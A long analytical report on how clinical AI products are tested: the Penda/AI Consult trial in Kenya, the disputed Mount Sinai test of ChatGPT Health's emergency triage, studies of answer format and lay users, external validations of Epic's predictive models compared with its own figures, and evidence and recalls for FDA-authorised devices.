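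Perhaps the advice was good but clinicians didn't act on it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 918 of them (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were not justified.

The trial had no equivalent of the coaching campaign, because the researchers wanted to test the tool in ordinary use. A clinic that pushed its staff harder might get more out of it. Still, the clinicians followed at least part of the advice in about three quarters of cases, so "only 19.5%" makes them sound more dismissive than they were. They also changed their treatment plans enough for the panel to notice.

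Following the tool's advice more often would also carry risks. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of the tool. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted 67 of these (58%) at least in part. By the paper's count, helpful advice reduced a risk to the patient in only 22% of the cases where the model offered it. The 58% and 22% aren't quite comparable, because partly adopting advice is easier than removing a risk. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed, and many of the recommendations rated as major concerns turned out to be matters of judgement.

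Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases from that version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by their standard, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore almost certainly applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. The later reviewers found major safety concerns in 2.5% of visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases is about 8%, so both results could be right about serious errors.

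Clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics, with a new random assignment, so some of the officers who now worked without the tool had probably used it for the previous 11 weeks. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had started to avoid some mistakes unprompted. If those who lost the tool kept these habits, they would have made fewer mistakes without it, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

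*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on AI safety in healthcare, uses the Kenyan results to argue that researchers should measure a model's advice, clinicians' use of it and patients' outcomes separately. At Penda, most of the advice was sound and clinicians used much of it, but the benefit to patients remains unknown. The trial's small size best explains the lack of a clear benefit, because even a tool that worked as well as the 2025 study implied would probably have produced an inconclusive result. Clinicians also did not use all of the advice, which may have made a small effect smaller. There may also have been no effect, since so many of these patients recover anyway.

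### A trial of a model that had been replaced

The trial tested GPT-4o, and its results were published in June 2026, nearly a year after the last patient enrolled. Korom and colleagues had already listed GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini as more capable OpenAI models in July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

A newer model might well catch more mistakes. The review of red alerts covered only the warnings the tool gave, not the problems it missed. In the 2025 study, physician raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green.

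But a better model would help less with the other obstacles. Most red alerts were already sound, and clinicians would still have to act on them. The most capable model may also be too slow to use. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, after finding that late advice did not change decisions. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 announcement that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." If that was right, the trial's result should apply fairly well to newer models.

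A larger trial would make the delay worse. Enrolling 128,000 patients at the same 16 clinics would take about three years at the original rate. Penda could keep the model fixed for that long and get a precise answer about an obsolete version, or update it along the way and get an average over several versions.

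## ChatGPT Health: a disputed independent test of emergency advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health about six months after the first results from Penda's clinics in Kenya. It advises patients directly, whereas AI Consult warned clinicians, who decided what to do. Within days of the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health's triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. They reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That percentage comes from two invented patients, and other researchers have since shown that the format of such a test can greatly change the result.

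### What OpenAI claimed at the launch

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the announcement of 7 January, describes a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. The new product was at first open only to a small group from a waitlist. (Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release about the test, gives it 40 million daily users, but that number seems to be for ChatGPT as a whole.)

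OpenAI's announcement contains no accuracy figure, but describes how much work went into the product. Over two years, more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI evaluated the model behind the product with its own test, HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians. It contrasted HealthBench with "exam-style questions", the kind Babylon had used, and called the result "support that people can trust".

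Users can't learn from six hundred thousand comments how often the product misses an emergency, though the comments may well have improved it. Epic and Babylon had at least published numbers that outsiders could dispute.

OpenAI also wrote that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but it said in the same announcement that physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That is triage, so it was fair to test it. One of the study's peer reviewers objected that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. This is probably right for a stroke, but someone whose asthma has been getting worse all day may not know whether it is an emergency, which is a good reason to ask a chatbot.

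### Sixty vignettes, two emergencies

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They sent ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes. The variants differed in the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative made a remark (such as "it's nothing serious"), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. They collected all 960 responses between 9 and 11 January 2026.

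Three physicians on the research team set the reference standard, using published guidelines and a scale with four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The 52% covers only the vignettes for which the emergency department was the single right answer. There were four of these, and they were the two versions of two scenarios. One was a 36-year-old man whose asthma had not settled after four uses of his inhaler. The other was a 23-year-old man with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The paper's supplement gives the results for each:

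| Scenario | Version | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | With measurements | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma | Symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Ketoacidosis | With measurements | 16 | 5 |
| Ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 64 | 33 (52%) |

All 33 of these responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of them were about the man with asthma. ChatGPT Health advised the patient with ketoacidosis to go to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses.

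If the 64 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 63%. They are not independent, because a model that misjudges a patient's asthma will usually misjudge it again when the patient is a woman or has no insurance. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per scenario, and ρ measures how alike responses to the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The published counts give a ρ of about 0.67. With 32 responses per scenario, the effective sample size is 64 / (1 + 31 × 0.67), or about 3. Two scenarios are too few to estimate ρ well, but they would be a poor sample of medical emergencies at any plausible value of ρ.

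The percentage therefore depends mostly on which emergencies the researchers chose. After a reviewer pointed out how few they had included, they tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis, and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, though that isn't the true rate either. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the product recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. This is plausible, but they are generalising from one patient with asthma and a few responses about another with diabetes.

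The same reviewer wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output. The paper reports that the four emergency vignettes came from two scenarios. Mount Sinai's press release doesn't mention this, and says that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reported under-triage in more than half of all cases, but the true count was 46 of 960 responses, about 5%.

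### What the variants did show

Repeating a vignette with small changes is a good way to test whether those changes affect the advice, because the illness stays the same. Among the borderline vignettes, the advice shifted to a different level in 13% of responses when the vignette included a remark from a friend or relative, compared with 3% when it didn't. Nearly all of the shifted advice was still acceptable. The study found no significant effect of race, but it could have missed a fairly large one. Four of the five incorrect ketoacidosis responses were for patients described as Black, which could easily be chance.

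The most worrying result concerned the banner ChatGPT can display with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests. The researchers then wrote five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In total, the banner appeared at least once for 4 of 14 vignettes.

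Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted because the banner was more reliable for patients at lower risk. The counts in the supplement support this only weakly. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses for those without a method and 16 of 96 for those with one, and each total comes from a single scenario. But a crisis warning that disappears because of an irrelevant blood test is a defect however often it happens. Normal results may have had a similar effect in the ketoacidosis case. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that patient only when it had his laboratory values, and in some explanations it described his normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring.

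### Did the answer format cause the errors?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt did rule out such conversations by instructing ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask something first.

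In the peer review file, the researchers defended the letter answers as a way to score responses reproducibly but conceded that free-form answers might contain more hedging. They had tried only one prompt template, in two versions to match the vignettes, so they couldn't say how much the format affected the results.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats. Enrico Coiera, who had criticised the Manipal and Babylon studies, is a co-author. In the first version, from March 2026, the researchers used 17 scenarios of their own. They gave each of five models an asthma case and asked it 25 times to answer with a letter and 25 times to answer in its own words. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

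| Model | Forced to pick a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

This shows that the format alone can make a model fail a case it would otherwise get right. It doesn't show that this happened to ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't test because it wasn't available in Australia. Their study was only a partial replication. They accessed the models through the developer API, language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the patient with ketoacidosis was much sicker than the one in the original study.

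A later version of the paper adds a closer comparison. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the changes to race, sex and other details. They also had a model rewrite each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a second physician checked the rewrites. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the same four emergency vignettes.

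| Wording | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's voice | One letter | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50% |

This time free text looked worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation restores performance, and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

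The free-text answers may not have been worse advice. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded these answers by converting each one to a letter on a four-level scale. Every answer they marked as under-triage got the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so sensible advice like this counts as a miss. The models may also have given different advice when they wrote freely. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because each format produced a new answer.

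### What remains of the finding

The answer format doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. The six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs when they were given the original prompt for the asthma patient with measurements and had to pick a letter. ChatGPT Health had chosen it in 3 of 16, and it gave the wrong answer on the exact variant that the other models answered correctly. The comparison is imperfect because the other models were newer and, according to the study log, ChatGPT Health was running a smaller model, gpt-5-mini. But it is good evidence that the product in January 2026 handled this patient worse than it could have.

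The symptoms-only version is harder to judge. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. The physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that emergency care was the only defensible advice for someone who can still speak in full sentences. The original team had a strong reason to label the other version an emergency, because it included a raised carbon dioxide level, which suggested that the patient's breathing was beginning to fail. They kept the emergency label for the symptoms-only version even though they had removed that measurement.

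The same problem affects the opposite error, over-triage. ChatGPT Health told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none to an emergency department. Of these 83 responses, 61 were for vignettes without measurements. For a patient with a sore throat, a mild fever and a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the product always recommended staying at home. Without the test result, it usually recommended seeing a doctor, often to get a strep test. The study counts that as a mistake, but many doctors would probably give the same advice.

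Mount Sinai's team said it would test updated versions. OpenAI told Pulse Today that it continually updates the model, and in its replies in the press it gave no figure of its own for missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later study of questions about breathing problems, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases. That is encouraging, especially because the worst failure in January was about asthma. But with 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, and the study tested a general-purpose model, not ChatGPT Health.

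### When ordinary people ask the questions

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their test was generous to the product, because real patients leave out information. They cited a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which 1,298 UK adults each imagined themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were worried about. Three groups could chat with a model for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

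The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in chats with users | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that chatbot advice is "substantially better than nothing". That may be true, but the models in this study were no better than a search engine, which most people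 already have.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one got advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

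On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats, 26 percentage points below what the models managed alone. At most 34.5% of the users' final answers included one, a further drop of at least 34 points after the models had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random.

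One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether its advice is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots gave high confidence ratings in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

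Bean's results count against OpenAI's defence that its product works through conversation, because participants could converse with the models and still did worse than the models did with the complete text. But those conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that were well behind the leaders by the time the paper came out in February 2026. OpenAI told Michigan Public that it had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may produce better questions, and in format tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text answers included at least one question. Neither study tested newer models in full conversations with real people, so it is unclear how much the questions would help.

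The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. A person who is really ill feels the symptoms and has more reason to describe them carefully, but may be frightened or confused.

### What a valid test needs

A test of this kind of product is valid only if its input, its output and the system tested all resemble real use, and the testers record which version they used. Each of the three studies meets only some of these conditions.

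| | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One message by physicians | One message, some in a patient's voice | Real people's own messages |
| Output scored | A letter | A letter, or prose converted to one | The person's decision after the chat |
| System | ChatGPT Health itself | Models without the product | Models in a research chat |
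| Version | gpt-5-mini, January 2026 | Named models and settings | Named models, autumn 2024 |

Missing facts in the input probably matter more than its style. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed only the wording and still asked for a letter, under-triage of the emergencies rose from 8 of 48 responses to 10. Their rewrites kept every fact, but Bean's participants often left facts out.

A second language model can play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than the humans, choosing the right level of care 57% of the time. They also varied much less, and their results for each scenario poorly predicted how humans did on it. The models' scores on medical exam questions predicted this no better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask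 questions and get the same replies. That would test whether a model asks for the right facts, but not whether a worried person understands the advice. Recruiting humans doesn't guarantee realism either. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which sets out a broader way to evaluate triage tools, concedes that its lay raters were young, healthy graduate students.

Vignettes remain useful because they have an agreed answer, put nobody at risk, and let testers include rare emergencies. Hospital records avoid the need for invented patients, but they don't show what a patient would type at home. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* describes a test of seven models on records of 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best models agreed with the doctors' urgency level 61.7% of the time.

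A vignette test needs enough different vignettes. Estimating a miss rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 separate emergencies (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). The Mount Sinai team collected 960 responses. It could have made a much better estimate with a tenth as many responses, one for each of 96 emergencies, although it would then have learned little about the effects of race or a friend's reassurance.

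Realistic output is harder to score than a single-letter answer because someone has to decide whether advice like "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is safe, and physicians disagree about that too. Bean and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring what the person decided to do, which is closer to what matters for the patient.

Testing the deployed product matters because it includes features outside the model. Only Ramaswamy and colleagues could have found the faulty crisis banner, which is part of ChatGPT rather than the model behind it. They also published every prompt and response, which let their critics trace the 52% figure to one patient with asthma.

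Outside testers have less control over the model version than over any other test condition, because ChatGPT Health's users can't choose the model or keep an old one. The Mount Sinai team ran the four textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model in between. The perfect score on strokes and the poor one on asthma may therefore come from different versions of the product.

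## How often vendor figures hold up

Most of the products described so far drew attention because something went wrong or somebody disputed a figure, so they can't show how common overstated claims are. Researchers would need a list of products picked for some other reason, with the vendor's figure and an outside result for each. The closest existing list covers only one vendor, Epic. Surveys of whole markets mostly count how many products have published evidence, without comparing that evidence with the vendors' claims.

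### Epic's models, claimed and measured

In *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) looked for every peer-reviewed external test of Epic's predictive models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. They averaged the AUROCs for each model with at least two studies and compared the results with the figures in Epic's documentation, which only customers can open.

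| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Range of outside results | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one result | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 5 |
| Death in the coming year (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 2 |
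| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 3 |

None of the outside figures is higher than Epic's, but three are within 0.03 of it and three are at least 0.11 lower. The gaps are easier to judge against 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. The share of the claimed advantage over guessing that survived outside testing is

(outside AUROC − 0.5) / (Epic's AUROC − 0.5)

The share retained was 97% for deterioration, 87% for readmission, 67% for the end-of-life index and 44% for missed appointments. For the first sepsis model, it was between 45% and 58%, depending on which end of Epic's range one uses.

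Patel and colleagues list the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models as falling short because Epic's interval for each lies above theirs. That rule is too strict for the readmission model, whose two intervals touch at 0.73 after rounding. The missed-appointment model did much worse, but the rule leaves it out because Epic gave no interval for it.

### The spread between hospitals

For every model with a pooled average, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. This percentage, called I², tends to be high when studies are this large because chance contributes very little, so the range of results is more informative. The deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The 95% interval for its average, 0.77 to 0.80, is therefore little help in predicting a new customer's result. Treating the 15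 published results as a sample from a bell curve gives a range of roughly 0.66 to 0.91 for the next hospital.

Much of the spread comes from who the patients were. For the end-of-life index, one study of people aged 65 or over included 99% of the patients and found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two studies covered about 2,150 cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Most of those patients were seriously ill, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The pooling method gave the three studies similar weight, so the average of 0.76 mostly reflects the results for cancer patients. For older people in general, the shortfall from the vendor's figure was 0.07, about half the shortfall in the table.

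The readmission model's worst result, 0.51, has a similar explanation. It came from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, usually through a drip. Four results from general inpatients in the United States fell between 0.71 and 0.76, so Epic's figure of 0.73 fairly described the model's performance in those hospitals.

A hospital that knew its AUROC would still have to choose a threshold. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life index flagged 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died, with a specificity of 70%. Among older adults, it flagged 23% of those who died, with a specificity of 98%.

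The averages also depend on which predictions each study counted. For the first sepsis model, Patel and colleagues used the 0.62 that Kamran's team found when counting only predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The same team got 0.87 when it counted predictions from the whole stay. Counting only the earlier predictions is the better test of a warning system, but Epic may not have tested its model that way.

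Patel and colleagues suspect that unflattering studies are less likely to be published, which would make the averages too high. The averages could also be too low, because a failure in software that hundreds of hospitals use makes a more interesting paper than a success.

Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had largely tested its first-generation models. That is a reasonable point about sepsis, since the AUROC Epic claimed for the second version held up. For the other models, it is a reason to wait for evidence, because Patel and colleagues knew of only one published outside test of any second-version model, and that was also a sepsis model.

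### Evidence across whole markets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None of them uses generative AI, so the list leaves out products like Pieces' summaries and ChatGPT Health. Surveys of authorised devices therefore cover only the more closely regulated part of the market.

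No survey yet covers all 1,614 devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the 903 authorised by August 2024. Makers had reported a clinical performance study for 56% and none for 24%. The public documents were unclear for the other 20%.

The study behind a vendor's figure can be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by 2023. The FDA summaries gave a sample size for 47% of them, with a median of 300, and mentioned only six randomised trials. If 60 of 300 patients have the disease and the software detects 54 of them, the vendor can advertise a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 80% and 95%.

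Far fewer devices meet a stricter definition of evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. In three of those trials, the main endpoint was a patient outcome such as death or serious illness. The title overstates the finding, because the researchers found trials by following links in the FDA's summaries, which would usually omit a trial that a university started after clearance. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, which is consistent with university trials having been missed. Three is therefore a minimum, although the true number is probably still a small fraction of 1,357.

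In Europe, evidence on clinical AI products often appears after they go on sale. When Antonissen and colleagues repeated a 2020 count of radiology products in 2023, the share with at least one peer-reviewed paper had risen from 36% to 66%. Among the 85 products in both counts, it rose from 39% to 81%. The share of products with evidence about diagnosis, treatment, health or costs rose from 18% to 31%. Products thus tend to acquire papers as they age, but early customers often have to buy without them. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, a survey of software that analyses scanned tissue, found a published external validation for 42% of 26 approved products. About half of the publications it found came out after approval.

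Fewer than half of the newer radiology papers were independent of the vendor, and 16% followed patients forward in time instead of using stored scans. Antonissen and colleagues counted independent papers, not products that had one, so the share of products with an independent test is unknown, though it can't be more than 66%.

### Recalls

Recalls might seem a more direct sign of trouble. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 US devices (4.8%) by August 2024, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, got a similar figure, 6% of 950 devices, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. Ren and colleagues broke their figure down by evidence:

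| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were recalled three times as often, but most of this difference may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware accounted for 29 of the 43 recalls, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to accuracy. After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined device with no reported safety problems had a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The intervals for these estimates overlap almost completely (1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%).

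A reported study may also provide little evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, found study design details for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a study.

Recalls are a poor measure of overstated accuracy. The most common problem reported among the recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), while problems with the output affected 10. Software that misses 15% of cancers instead of the advertised 10% doesn't produce an error message, so a hospital can't report the shortfall unless it measures the software's accuracy.

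### Tests of other products

Some products have done well. The Sepsis ImmunoScore estimates a patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours from up to 22 facts about them, including two blood markers of inflammation. In April 2024 it became the first AI tool for sepsis that the FDA authorised. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 0.85 on the 2,366 patients used to build it, 0.80 on 393 others from the same hospitals, and 0.81 on 698 patients at three new hospitals.

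The developers had planned a single test group that included patients from the hospitals where they built the model. The FDA told them to separate out the new hospitals, and the 0.81 comes from those. That result is external but not independent, because the developers ran the study. It also covers only patients whose doctors already suspected an infection and had ordered a blood culture. The ImmunoScore may help a doctor decide how worried to be, but it was not tested for finding sepsis that nobody suspects.

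Duke University's Sepsis Watch performed well outside Duke. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.94 on later patients at Duke, a figure reported in the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

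In this study, the site with the highest AUROC had the lowest sepsis rate, about 1% of visits. The same was true in the four-site test of Epic's second model. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 16% of alerts at that low-sepsis site in this study were correct, compared with 24% at the main hospital. Most of the researchers worked at Duke. They used stored records, so the next step would be a silent evaluation.

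Breast screening has the strongest evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial, funded by public bodies and cancer charities, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI software or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software helped radiologists find 29% more cancers with 44% less reading.

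*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is too strong, because the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without could easily be chance.

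Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. In this trial sensitivity means

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. The published rates imply roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others may have been cancers that the next screening round would have caught later, which would be a real benefit. Longer follow-up would help to settle this. The trial still provides much better evidence than an accuracy figure, because it tested whether radiologists could safely read less.

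Two other prospective studies described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* had similar results. In one, a radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the other, in South Korea, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

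*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports an independent test at two children's emergency departments. When the test accounted for the alert threshold and the timing of alerts, the model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. But after the departments switched it on, children with sepsis got fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was borderline.

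Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7% of sepsis patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop probably overstates the model's effect, because the departments also diagnosed sepsis more often. Deaths among sepsis patients hardly changed as a share of all visits, from 1.7 to 1.6 per 10,000. The vendor's accuracy figure did not hold up, but the alert may have sped up care.

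### How large the typical overstatement is

Based on the Epic review, a model that a hospital uses without retraining will probably have an AUROC that matches the vendor's figure or falls short of it by up to about 0.15. This rough estimate comes from six models by one company, and a shortfall isn't inevitable, since Sepsis Watch and Epic's second sepsis model had better results.

Even an honest vendor should expect its model to score somewhat lower at a new hospital than the vendor reported, so a lower score is not evidence that anyone misreported a result. A company usually builds several candidate models and sells the one that scored best. Part of that score is luck, which won't recur at the next hospital. Patel and colleagues also point to differences between patients, changes over time and differences in how hospitals set up the software.

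The share of all products whose figures hold up is a different matter. If T is the share of products with an outside test, and H is the share of those whose figures held up, the share for the whole market lies between

T × H and T × H + (1 − T)

The lower limit assumes that every untested product would fail, and the upper limit that every one would pass. For the digital pathology products, T, the share tested, is 0.42. If vendor figures had held up for half of the tested products, the share for all 26 could be from 21% to 79%. Counting only independent tests would widen the range.

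Narrowing the estimate of how often vendor figures hold up would mean assuming that untested products resemble tested ones, and they may not. Vendors that trust their products may be more willing to let outsiders test them, which would make the tested products better than average. But researchers may prefer to test products that clinicians complain about, which would make the tested products worse than average.

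Some of the missing evidence probably exists already. Huang and colleagues found that most US hospitals with predictive models say they check the accuracy of all or most of them. Patel and colleagues searched more than seven years of journals and found 22 studies of the models sold by the country's largest supplier. If hospitals published their internal checks, including those in which the software performed as the vendor had said, researchers could directly estimate how often vendor figures hold up.

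## Which checks would have caught each failure

Checks could have caught most of the problems in the seven cases before the product reached patients, often using data the vendor already had. But the problems were of different kinds, so they needed different checks. Google could have learned a lot about Thai clinics by counting rejected photographs, but a similar count would not help a hospital verify Pieces' error rate.

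### Seven products and eight checks

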